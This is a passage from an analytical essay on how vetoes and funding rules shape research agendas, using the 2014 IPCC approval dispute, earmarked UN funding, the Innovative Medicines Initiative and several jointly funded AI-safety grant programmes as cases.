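After days of talks, the authors offered to keep roughly the same groups but remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on methods. Several governments still refused. The meeting then deleted two paragraphs, part of a third, and four figures, three that used the income groups and one that showed emissions by region. One country asked for a pointer to the relevant parts of the full report, but China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and the meeting also removed two chapter references. Madagascar, Mexico and Saint Lucia joined the United States, Britain and others in expressing concern about losing the figures, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries.

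The deletions also removed less controversial material. One deleted figure compared the emissions produced inside a country's borders with those caused by what its people consume, and many delegates regretted losing it.

The section on international cooperation shrank even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped draft it, described the process in a letter to the working group's leaders. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reports that a small group of delegates started on the section at about 11 pm on the last Friday and had two hours to find acceptable wording. They deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its headings. Stavins did not blame any particular country. Several of the delegates, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were editing an assessment of their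 own work.

Other findings survived strong objections. Several developing countries wanted to remove the statement that keeping greenhouse gases to about 450 parts per million would mean cutting global emissions by 40–70% by 2050. The final summary kept those figures and added comparable ones for less demanding targets. It also kept the finding that fossil fuels and industry had produced about 78% of the growth in emissions since 1970. The full report and its longer Technical Summary did not change.

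The case fits Underdal's law better than Scharpf's trap, because each sentence was new and had no force until every government accepted it. But the least willing government changed from issue to issue. Saudi Arabia resisted text on fossil fuel subsidies, Brazil had the word "risks" removed from a sentence on bioenergy, and the United States objected to the term "global commons". When each member can remove what it dislikes, the result can be weaker than what any member would have written alone.

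The approved text also needed the authors' agreement, so they had some power to refuse. In an account from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Stavins explains that he gave in because the governments would otherwise have rejected the document. The authors' veto gave them little bargaining power because using it to save one section would have meant losing the whole summary.

### Disagreement about the harm

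Stavins concluded that the process "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". The working group's three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They confirmed that text had been removed because governments were unlikely to approve it, but considered the summary scientifically credible because the authors had agreed to it and the full report was intact. Co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer also denied that it had become a summary "by policymakers", in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where he worked.

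Every sentence left in a summary can be accurate while the summary as a whole gives a poor picture of what researchers found. Christopher Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, defended the approval process as entirely consistent with the science, but conceded that some sentences had become "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements".

How much the omissions matter depends on what people read. A philosopher who was a Working Group III author called the Technical Summary fuller and more reliable in the magazine tpm (2014), but thought that its name put readers off. The shorter summary attracts more attention, so many policymakers probably never saw the missing figures, although they were available to anyone who looked.

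That July, the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had helped write the report. Victor and two colleagues defended the income groups and printed a deleted chart. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) reports Victor's objection that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had reviewed for years. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) argued in *Political implications of data presentation* that approval was worth keeping because it gave governments a sense of ownership that ordinary technical reports lack, and that scientists and officials should talk earlier. Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on earlier drafts gave any sign of the fight over country data.

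Nobody can rerun the meeting without vetoes, so the disagreement depends on a guess about how governments would have treated an independent summary. The deletions were a pure loss if governments would have used that summary just as much. But if they would have ignored it, a weaker text that they had all endorsed may have been worth more.

### Five explanations for a weak agenda

People use "drift" for at least five different things. Gridlock means members cannot agree to replace an outdated programme. Dilution by compromise means they weaken a proposal until everyone can accept it. Redirection means one dominant sponsor imposes a new agenda. A narrow founding scope leaves a subject out from the beginning. Honest convergence means researchers settle on a smaller programme because the evidence shows this is what can be done well.

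All five can leave a body with a modest list of projects, but they leave different traces in its documents.

| Explanation | Charter | Budget | Drafts and minutes | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridlock | Any change needs near-unanimity; old programmes continue by default | Shares stay fixed, or new money is added on top | Members keep proposing replacements that fail | Same subjects after needs have changed |
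| Dilution by compromise | Several members can block a text or project | Little money for contested work | Specific content disappears after members object | Vaguer than the research behind them |
| Redirection | One sponsor has special rights, or supplies money or access that nobody can replace | Spending shifts when that sponsor's terms change | New priorities match the sponsor's; others object or hear late | Specific work on the sponsor's subject |
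| Narrow founding scope | Excludes the subject | Never any money for it | Nobody proposes it after the founding | Consistent from the first year |
| Honest convergence | Researchers can change plans for technical reasons | Projects end after trials fail | Objections cite evidence, and people with no stake share them | Precise claims and published failures |

Failed attempts to change a programme are better evidence of gridlock than a steady budget, which may only mean that members still like the programme. In West Germany, a stronger sign of gridlock than steady budgets was that the federal government had to pay for new regional programmes while the old ones continued.

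Dilution and honest convergence are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases a bold draft becomes a cautious final text. The reasons for each change matter more than its size. Stavins (2014) reports a case of dilution in *Understanding the IPCC*. He says that governments cut his section because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, and that they did not dispute its scientific validity. By contrast, the authors in Berlin had a technical reason for leaving the most demanding climate scenarios out of their database, since only two studies had modelled them, with incompatible models. They also had no evident interest in the omission.

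Even a good record doesn't always show whether an edit was made for scientific or political reasons. The Berlin draft stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, had occurred in the past 40 years. China questioned the confidence level because estimates of emissions from forests and land use were uncertain. The authors defended the confidence level, but the final sentence said "about half" and left out the two totals, which readers could still calculate from the sentences that followed. China gave a scientific reason, and 55% is about half, but a government can also find a technical reason to remove a figure it dislikes. Two useful checks are whether the government demands the same certainty from findings that suit it and whether specialists with nothing at stake agree with the objection.

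Asking who became worse off is a more useful way to detect redirection than looking for vague outputs, because redirected work can be specific and even ambitious. If the share of spending on severe risks in the three-member body drops from 40% to the company's ideal of 10%, the government and the university both end up further from what they want. They would not have chosen this freely without compensation, so an investigator should look for a side payment, a threat to leave or a change in the terms of a grant. A shift just after a large funder renews its grant is also suspicious, though the funder may only have agreed to pay for what the staff already wanted to do.

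A narrow founding scope is not drift, because the body never did the excluded work. But the founders may have reached that scope by diluting a broader proposal, or because one sponsor insisted on it. Only drafts from before the founding can show which happened. The same problem recurs whenever a body plans new work. Pearce and Mahony (2023) note that governments approve the outlines of IPCC reports as well as their final content, so a subject can be dropped before anyone has written about it.

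Writers may also remove material because they expect an objection. Before the Berlin meeting, the authors had dropped a paragraph on international cooperation and fair effort-sharing while revising the draft in response to comments. Someone who compared only the last draft with the final summary would have missed that change. If a research body's staff have learned which proposals fail, their drafts may pass without any edits. Interviews with former staff and lists of rejected ideas are then better evidence than minutes.

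More than one explanation can be true. The German education plan was diluted first and then gridlocked. An AI safety body could drop one kind of test because it did not work and another because a member disliked the results, so each decision needs its own evidence.

A change of name does not establish any of the five. A dominant sponsor might demand a new name, members might choose a bland one as a compromise, or researchers might want one that describes their work more accurately. Members deadlocked over the programme may still agree on a new name. NIST's consortium and the network of government AI institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, but the evidence of what changed has to come from comparing their goals, projects, staff and spending before and after. Work can also change under the same name. In Berlin, the section on international cooperation lost almost three-quarters of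 its text, and the document was still called a summary for policymakers.

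## How funding rules shape a shared agenda

The governments in Berlin could delete text because the rules gave each of them a veto. Even without a vote, a funder can have a similar effect on a research programme through the terms of its funding.

### Influence without a vote

Matched funding gives companies the most power when the rule applies to each project separately. Suppose a government will pay half the cost of any project if companies pay the other half. A £4 million project that no company wants cannot start, even if the government has £20 million unspent. The companies have no vote over the government's money, but a project cannot go ahead if none of them will fund it. A looser rule would require the companies to match the government's total spending instead of its spending on each project. The government could then fund projects that no company wants, as long as the companies spent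 enough on other work.

The effect of an earmark depends on how much unrestricted money a body has. Suppose a body has £10 million of unrestricted income and plans to spend £2 million of it on severe risks. If a foundation adds £1 million earmarked for severe risks, spending on them can rise to £3 million. But the staff can also move £1 million of unrestricted money to other subjects, which leaves spending on severe risks at £2 million. They can't fully offset an earmark larger than the £2 million they had planned to spend, so a £3 million earmark guarantees at least £3 million for severe risks.

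Earmarks can also use up unrestricted money. If donors earmark £8 million of a £10 million budget, the board controls the other £2 million. But if managers, offices and computing make the projects cost 20% more than the donors pay, the board has to cover the extra £1.6 million, leaving £400,000 for everything else.

Staff who avoid contentious work before a renewal may be acting reasonably. Suppose a company gives a research body £5 million a year and decides each December whether to continue. The staff believe that a critical study of AI companies would raise the chance of losing the money from 5% to 15%. The study would add £500,000 to the expected loss, so a director may drop it without asking the company. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the "rule of anticipated reactions". Staff can also guess wrongly and avoid a subject that the funder would have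 accepted.

A three-year commitment gives staff time to finish the study and show other results before the next decision, although three times as much money is then at stake. Staggered renewal dates also help, because a body can survive a refusal more easily when it faces one funder's decision at a time.

### Assessed and voluntary money

An assessed contribution is a compulsory payment, usually based on a formula the members have agreed on. A voluntary contribution may be earmarked or unrestricted, and unrestricted money is often called core funding. Equal membership dues, such as those the Frontier Model Forum appears to charge, are a private counterpart of assessed contributions, at least while a company remains a member.

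The United Nations relied at first on assessed contributions, which are compulsory. Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, traces how donors gained control of spending while the voting rules stayed the same. Early technical assistance programmes depended on voluntary contributions, which already gave donors more influence than assessed ones, but the rules prohibited earmarks. Members began to relax that prohibition in the 1960s, after the Netherlands, Sweden and others offered money for specific purposes. These governments wanted to add to the unrestricted money so that the UN could do more, not to take control away from its governing bodies. About 40 years later, earmarked money was dominant, and donors were using it in place of unrestricted money.

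By 2021, donors were earmarking 61% of the UN's $60 billion in total funding, and nearly 80% of the money for its development system, the agencies that deliver aid and run projects. *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* (Linnér and Reinsberg, 2026) puts the earmarked share of development and humanitarian assistance at about 81% in 2023. *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (Global Observatory, 2024) reports earmarked shares of 97% for the World Food Programme, 87% for UNICEF and 65% for UN Women. Three donors supplied 38% of all voluntary funding in 2022.

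Most UN bodies give each country one vote, but Graham thinks these votes control less than the UN's supporters and some of its critics believe. Supporters value the rule because it gives poorer countries an equal say, and those critics dislike it for the same reason. Where donors have earmarked four-fifths of the money, however, a majority of governments can decide how to spend only the remaining fifth.

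Earmarks can attract money that donors would not otherwise give, and they help governments show their voters what the money bought. For a new body, the realistic alternative to earmarked money may be no money rather than unrestricted money.

Funding rules are also hard to reverse. In 2018, UN members adopted a Funding Compact, in which donors agreed to provide more unrestricted money and UN agencies promised to be more open and efficient. The unrestricted share of voluntary funding has since fallen. Graham expects that any return to unrestricted money would probably reduce total funding.

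Unrestricted contributions do not make a body secure either. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* reports that core and earmarked contributions to international development organisations both fell sharply in 2024, taking the total from $107.6 billion to $91.3 billion. Four governments supply almost half the funding of more than 200 such organisations, according to the Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance*, so an organisation could remove every earmark and still depend on a few governments. Even assessed contributions give large payers some power, because a government can pay late or withhold its share. Linnér and Reinsberg note that large contributors to the UN have at times done this for political reasons.

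### What earmarks do to the work

In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) test whether earmarks make aid organisations less effective. They start from the idea that each donor's separate reporting demands take staff time away from the project.

Linnér and Reinsberg summarise this and later research, much of it by Reinsberg. Across organisations, a 30-percentage-point rise in the earmarked share of funding is associated with a statistically significant decline in the quality of management and procedures, though headline measures of output stay stable. In evaluations of thousands of development projects, those with earmarked money performed worse on average and cost more to supervise. Other studies compared similar areas within countries and found that the UN Development Programme's core-funded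 projects were associated with improvements in the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, while earmarked projects showed no comparable effect.

Donors may earmark money for harder problems or places, which would make earmarked projects look worse than they are. Comparing similar areas reduces this bias but can't remove it. The results also come from aid delivery, and a research body has fewer local conditions to adapt to. But its staff must still change direction when an experiment fails, and a narrow earmark can prevent that. The finding about reporting burdens probably applies best to research, since ten donors with ten reporting formats would create as much work for a laboratory as for an aid agency.

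### One staff, several funders

In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent. A body has multiple principals when several funders or governments each give it instructions. B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this situation in two 1986 papers, *Common Agency* and *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*. In the second, each principal offers the agent a list of payments, one for each action the agent might take, and the agent chooses the action that pays it the most.

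Suppose a foundation and a company make such offers to a laboratory that can do only one of three projects, and whose staff care only about income:

| Project | Value to the foundation | Value to the company | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that name companies | £600,000 | £0 | £600,000 |
| General guide to testing | £400,000 | £350,000 | £750,000 |
| Study of downloadable models | £0 | £500,000 | £500,000 |

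In one equilibrium, the foundation offers £350,000 for the tests and £150,000 for the guide. The company offers £350,000 for the study and £200,000 for the guide. Each project would bring the laboratory £350,000, and the laboratory writes the guide. Neither funder can do better by changing its offers. The foundation gains £250,000 from the guide after paying its share, and would gain less if it paid enough to secure the tests.

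The laboratory writes the guide because it has the highest combined value to the two funders. Bernheim and Whinston show that, under certain conditions, competing offers produce this result more generally. A compromise can therefore be the best outcome for the funders. If each funder valued the guide at only £100,000, the foundation would outbid the company and the laboratory would run the tests. But the outcome reflects only the values of those who make offers. If the tests were worth another £1 million to the public, and nobody bid on the public's behalf, the laboratory would still write the guide.

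*Common Agency* deals with the harder case where funders cannot observe everything the agent does. Funders who act separately may then do worse than they would under a single joint contract. For instance, each may leave the costly checking of the agent's work to the others.

Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney applied principal–agent theory to the World Bank in *Delegation to International Organizations* (2003). They distinguish multiple principals, who each have a separate contract with the agent, from a collective principal, whose members must agree among themselves before giving the agent a single instruction. The Bank's member governments act collectively through its board. Nielson and Tierney argue that the Bank's environmental reforms followed when enough powerful members wanted them and could credibly threaten the Bank. While members of a collective principal disagree, staff can continue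 much as before.

Governments that pay into a common budget have to agree on how to spend it, but a government that earmarks its money has its own contract with the staff. Over its history, the UN has largely moved from common budgets to earmarked funding.

Disagreement among funders gives staff the most freedom when the money is unrestricted, the mandate is broad and no single funder is essential. If five funders each give £2 million, a director who annoys one of them risks losing a fifth of the budget, and another may like the disputed project enough to replace the money. The director also knows more about the work than any of the funders. Tsebelis attributes the same kind of freedom to courts and civil servants when the politicians above them cannot agree.

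Competing funders paralyse a body when the same project must satisfy all of them. One funder may require a laboratory to publish its test results at once, and another may forbid publication until a company has reviewed them. A study that needs money from both cannot meet both conditions, so it will not happen. Funding projects separately avoids the deadlock, but the body may then become a set of small programmes under one name, without a common agenda.

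### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) was a partnership between the European Union and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), the drug industry's trade association. It paid for research that several companies were willing to do together, such as work on better ways to test medicines. Its second phase began in 2014 with a budget of €3.276 billion. The EU promised half of this in cash. Drug companies promised €1.425 billion, mostly as staff time and access to laboratories, and other organisations could supply the remaining €213 million.

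In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two campaign groups accused the industry of keeping IMI from working on epidemics. Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020) cites minutes from a March 2018 meeting of IMI's governing board. IMI did not publish such minutes, and the campaigners used freedom of information requests in their research. By their account, the European Commission, which represented the EU on the board, proposed making "biopreparedness" (preparedness for epidemics) a "regulatory topic" for IMI, and the industry side rejected it.

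The word "regulatory" suggests work on how authorities assess and approve products, which would be narrower than a programme to develop vaccines. In their announcement, *New reports* (2020), the campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory make the wider charge that lobby groups had prevented meaningful investment in subjects such as epidemic preparedness. One rejected topic is weak evidence for that charge. IMI had also paid for Ebola research, including nearly €5 million for a project on a leading vaccine candidate, but only after the 2014 outbreak in West Africa had begun and the Commission had asked.

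IMI's statutes determined who could refuse the proposal. They gave the EU 50% of the votes, which it had to cast as a block, and divided the rest among the other members in proportion to their contributions (Council of the European Union, 2014). The board had to seek consensus. If it failed, a decision needed 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. Without consensus, the Commission therefore needed half of the other members' votes to pass anything. If EFPIA held all of those votes and divided them equally among its five representatives, the Commission needed the support of three.

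The Commission and EFPIA could thus each veto the board's decisions, and the board had to approve the yearly work plan and each call for proposals. When the campaigners asked how IMI protected the public interest, the board replied that it could not adopt any decision without the Commission's agreement. That was true, but the veto only let the Commission stop projects it disliked, and it could not start one that industry opposed.

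The matching rule also gave the industry a de facto veto. A member of IMI's Scientific Committee, which advised the board, told the campaigners that a project useful to society would not happen if no company offered matching resources. Even if the Commission had won the 2018 vote, it would have needed companies willing to work on biopreparedness. In 2019, a shortfall in companies' commitments threatened to delay a call for proposals, and EFPIA had to ask their research heads what they could realistically provide.

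Companies also had a large part in writing the proposals that reached the board. Seven "strategic governing groups" developed the topics, and in some of them company representatives outnumbered those of the Commission or the Scientific Committee by up to 20 to one. An official interim evaluation found that these groups had a very significant impact on the board's decisions, while the Scientific Committee and a group representing national governments had no significant influence. Industry considered its role justified because companies supplied half the project budgets. The statutes allowed companies to count advisory group costs towards their contribution if the work plan provided for it.

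EFPIA's *statement on the Corporate Europe Observatory Report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative*, issued on 25 May 2020, calls the report a "biased, misrepresentation". It lists results from more than 100 projects, including 69 new drug targets and eight clinical trial networks with over 1,885 sites. These results are relevant to whether IMI was useful, but the statement does not mention the biopreparedness proposal, so it neither denies nor explains the refusal.

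The companies may have refused because they saw little profit in the subject, or because they thought another body was already doing the work. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccines against epidemic diseases, had EU backing, and according to the 2018 minutes, IMI expected no immediate joint investment with it. The refusal kept the topic out of IMI but did not prevent the Commission from supporting such research elsewhere. Whether the proposed work would have helped against COVID-19 is unknown.

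The campaigners also compared IMI's projects with the World Health Organization's 2013 list of 25 priority areas for medicines research. They found 17 projects on Alzheimer's disease, 12 on diabetes and 10 on cancer, all subjects in which companies already invested heavily, and none in seven of the priority areas. Their method was crude because they searched project descriptions for keywords and counted projects instead of money. They counted no projects on heart disease, for example, although IMI listed three cardiovascular projects. IMI also had nine projects on drug-resistant infections, a field that companies often avoid because it pays badly. IMI said it focused on the health of Europeans and tried not to duplicate other EU programmes. In July 2020, after exchanging letters with IMI, Corporate Europe Observatory posted a revised version of the report with a new subtitle for its section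 on Ebola.

Judging by the documents, IMI's scope was more likely narrow from the start than the result of a later takeover by industry. Before IMI existed, the Commission asked EFPIA to identify the main barriers to medical innovation. EFPIA's answer became the basis of the first research agenda, which did not include Ebola. The Commission, as the public funder, accepted an agenda led by industry, then found in 2018 that it could not add a subject of its own. Any member could leave with six months' notice, but the Commission's departure would have ended the partnership over one topic.

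IMI's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, has more industry partners, which should make it easier to find one willing to match public money. Alzheimer Europe's *European Commission and European industry associations publish draft Strategic Research* (2021) reports that five industry associations and the Commission developed the initiative's research agenda together. But small companies working on drug-resistant infections still see EFPIA's interest as a requirement. Slides on their views in the European Commission's *Breaking barriers to effective funding for innovative medical countermeasures* (2025) list the "need for EFPIA appetite in the topic" among the programme's drawbacks.

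### Choosing topics or choosing people

IMI is one case, and campaigners chose it because they disliked it. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), a scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, maps wider evidence from 36 studies. Nineteen compared the topics of research with and without industry sponsors, and showed that companies tend to favour work on products and activities they can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents to show how industries had promoted topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

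Recent work on AI has found similar differences in topic but offers less evidence about their cause. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five leading AI companies and six US universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as model alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The company papers came from the companies' own researchers and their collaborators, so the study does not measure what happens when a company pays an independent university group.

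Max Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) studied industry funding in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*. Among about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited other industry-funded papers. That could narrow the range of ideas in the field, but citations are not enough to tell whether the money changed anyone's choice of subject.

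Researchers with grants can end up studying different topics from those without, either through selection, where funders pick people who already agree with them or already do the work they want, or through influence, where the money changes what people do. Suppose 50 of a field's 100 researchers study the criminal misuse of AI and the other 50 study failures of companies' own models. If a company gives grants to 20 of the misuse researchers, all its grantees study misuse, compared with 30 of the 80 researchers without grants, even though nobody has changed subject.

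The choice of grantees can still change what the field studies. If each of the 20 grantees hires two assistants to work on misuse, the share of researchers studying it rises from 50% to 64% (90 of 140). This can happen without the company interfering with any grantee, so a rule against interference would not prevent it. The remedy would have to be a different way of choosing grantees, or money from another funder for the neglected subject.

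The internal documents in Fabbri and colleagues' review are better evidence of deliberate agenda-setting than comparisons of topics, because they record what companies were trying to do. The IMI minutes are useful for the same reason. EFPIA itself wrote that IMI projects sometimes "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway", which suggests that companies' existing plans partly determined where public money went.

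Where no such documents exist, an investigator can compare the same researchers' topics before and after a grant. They can test the grant's effect better by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should have had similar interests beforehand. If only the winners later move towards the funder's subjects, the money probably caused the change. Outsiders can run this test only if the funder keeps and releases its application scores.

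## University programmes and jointly funded grants

Jointly funded grant programmes usually make their decisions in the same order. The call for proposals sets the subject and who may apply. Reviewers score the proposals, and an official or a board approves the awards. The funders and the university then agree who will own the results and whether anyone may delay their publication.

Early decisions about a grant programme limit later ones. Suppose 500 research groups have ideas for making AI safer, but a call for proposals accepts only projects led by computer scientists, which excludes 300 of the groups. Even independent reviewers can then choose only from the other 200. A company that helps write the call therefore influences the programme even if it never sees a proposal.

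Three programmes publish enough of their rules for a comparison. The first is a programme on fairness in AI that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began with Amazon in 2019. The programme's terms are in its first call for proposals, NSF (2019). The second is the Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The third is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which takes yearly fees from companies.

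| Decision | NSF and Amazon | Alignment Project | Stanford centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Call issued in both names | AI Security Institute, with outside advisers | Faculty; companies may make suggestions |
| Review | NSF and outside experts; Amazon excluded | Institute staff, then an independent panel; each funder may also score | No competition; the programme pools the fees |
| Approval | NSF | Selection board | Faculty director |
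| Ownership | Researchers may patent inventions but must license them to NSF and Amazon | Recipient, with a licence to the Alignment Project | Companies get no special rights |
| Delay to publication | Researchers may hold back data and software while they file patents | Depends on the funder and the project | None for companies' benefit; results go to members and the public alike |

### Amazon and the fairness programme

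NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to their joint programme, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. Expected funding in the first call was $7.6 million for six to nine projects. In the most recent round, in 2022, 13 projects were selected, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. NSF has since archived the programme.

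NSF did not let Amazon take part in the review, observe it or see any proposals. Amazon received only totals, such as the number of proposals received and the number in each rating category. After NSF chose the winners, it gave Amazon the researchers' names and budgets so that Amazon could pay its share.

Amazon had more contact with the projects after that. Each project had separate agreements with NSF and Amazon, and each funder managed its own agreement at its discretion. Amazon could require reports, calls and site visits, but researchers were told not to share anything confidential with it. Its staff could advise a project only with the researchers' consent.

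Amazon also had a small formal veto over licensing. Researchers had to release their code under licences that let anyone, including Amazon, build it into closed commercial products. A team that wanted to use a licence requiring others to share their changes needed an exception from both NSF and Amazon.

The law professor Yochai Benkler criticised the programme in the journal *Nature*. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he argued that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society. He wanted public money for this research and governments to make companies share data with independent researchers.

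*NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (AIwire, 2019) reports NSF's reply. The agency pointed out that Amazon had no role in selection, that the results would be open, and that many other organisations would benefit. This answers the fear that Amazon would pick friendly researchers, but not Benkler's complaint about framing, which concerns the earlier choice of subject.

The call gives that complaint some support. It asked for "computational research", said that each project leader should have expertise in computer science, and stated that funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A legal scholar who wanted to ask whether employers should use hiring algorithms at all would have had trouble fitting that question into the call. However, the call also invited work on accountability and harmful bias, and NSF's computer science directorate might have written much the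 same text without Amazon. Comparing this call with ones NSF wrote alone would better test Amazon's influence.

Outsiders also have trouble measuring how much each project depended on Amazon. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the budgets in its public list of awards include only NSF's share.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now puts its first round at more than £27 million for over 60 projects, and lists 16 backers:

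- The public bodies are the AI safety or security institutes of Britain, Canada and Australia, UK Research and Innovation, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.
- Four are companies that develop AI models or supply computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS).
- The other seven are the research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

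OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, enough to pay for about 12 projects at an average of £450,000 each.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the research agenda's two main questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Under these questions the institute lists problems for particular disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and it also accepts good ideas that are not on the list. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says its writers deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". A programme that funded only what every backer already liked would be unlikely to start with such areas.

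The scope still excludes some topics. For example, criminals' misuse of an AI system that works as intended falls outside both questions unless an applicant can connect it to the control of misaligned systems.

Applicants to the Alignment Project first sent a short proposal, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Those who passed spent several weeks improving their proposals with one of these researchers, known as a research sponsor. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final panel because they might favour the applicants they had helped.

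The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived and 101 reached the second stage. Over nine-tenths of the rejections therefore happened before the independent panel saw any applications. The institute also wrote the agenda, so it probably had more influence over the first round than any company.

The rules may nevertheless give companies some influence over which projects are funded. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. The guidance does not explain how much these scores count, and the institute has not announced whether any company has used this right. A project that one company scores low may still be funded if other funders like it, so the right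 seems more useful for promoting projects a company favours than for blocking those it opposes.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI wrote that its grant did not affect the selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects that could receive money. If reviewers have already ranked the proposals, extra money lets the board fund projects further down the list without changing the order. Accepting a company's money at this stage is safer than asking for it before the review, provided that the company does not choose which of the remaining projects to support.

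Some advisers on the project's research focus have other interests in the field. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant in the first round. The institute checked for conflicts of interest during assessment, and advising on the agenda is separate from choosing grants. But an adviser can help make a subject a priority before anyone applies to work on it.

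Recipients still depend on the funders after they win a grant. The institute normally pays them monthly for work already done, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and it rarely negotiates the funding agreement. Paying this way helps the institute catch failing projects, but a small research group may not be able to cover its costs if a payment is late while it argues about a change of direction.

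When the institute announced the first awards, it promised another round that summer. It later closed applications and wrote that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Most projects were meant to last six months to two years, so some of the funded researchers may need a new funder soon.

### Company members at Stanford

The Stanford Center for AI Safety runs an industrial affiliates programme, in which companies pay a yearly fee to support research in one field and meet the people doing it. The centre's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective members, lists membership at $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year. The centre promises "direct influence on research direction", and companies at the highest level can work with faculty to define flagship projects that address their own most pressing problems.

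The university's rules are stricter. Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019) lets companies suggest research, but faculty choose the topics and participants. The university's *Guidelines* require each programme to pool its fees and forbid it from promising particular results in return. A company that wants a specific project must sign a separate research contract. Companies that give extra money may ask that it go to a particular area or professor, but the programme's director decides.

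The brochure and the rules are consistent only if "direct influence" means advice that faculty are free to ignore. In practice, faculty may find it hard to ignore. The centre hopes that companies will stay for three years, but they decide each year whether to renew, so a director who wants another $300,000 has a reason to favour their suggestions.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety names three corporate members: the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, the consulting firm Accenture, and NRI. It calls the first two "core" members. Under an earlier set of the centre's terms, core members paid $300,000 a year and associate members paid $100,000. If Torc and Accenture still pay the core fee and NRI pays the associate fee, the three contribute $700,000 a year, and losing one core member would remove 43% of that. Stanford requires each affiliates programme to have at least two active corporate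 members and may deactivate a programme that has fewer. The centre could continue without its affiliates programme because it has other sponsors, including two federal agencies.

Those earlier terms gave core members a place on the centre's board of advisers and a chance to "help define the research agenda". The 2026 brochure does not list a board seat among the benefits. Over the same period the centre's research areas grew from three to five, and now include the safety of large general-purpose models. None of the three corporate members is a leading developer of such models, so the centre does not seem to have made the change for their benefit. It may have wanted to attract new members, or its faculty's interests may have changed along with the field.

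The same university allows companies more influence in other programmes. A company that pays $5 million a year to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gets a fund of $1.155 million, or 23% of its fee, for research and other activities that match its priorities, according to the institute's *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025). Companies that paid $250,000 a year to Stanford's Natural Gas Initiative had a permanent seat on a board that helped set research priorities, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019). Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, told the newspaper that outsiders should be able to examine the conditions attached to any such programme.

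A company can have more influence through a joint laboratory in which it is the only corporate partner, because it may help set the lab's scope. MIT and IBM relaunched their joint lab in April 2026 and added quantum computing to its work on AI (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, 2026).

### What a university can refuse

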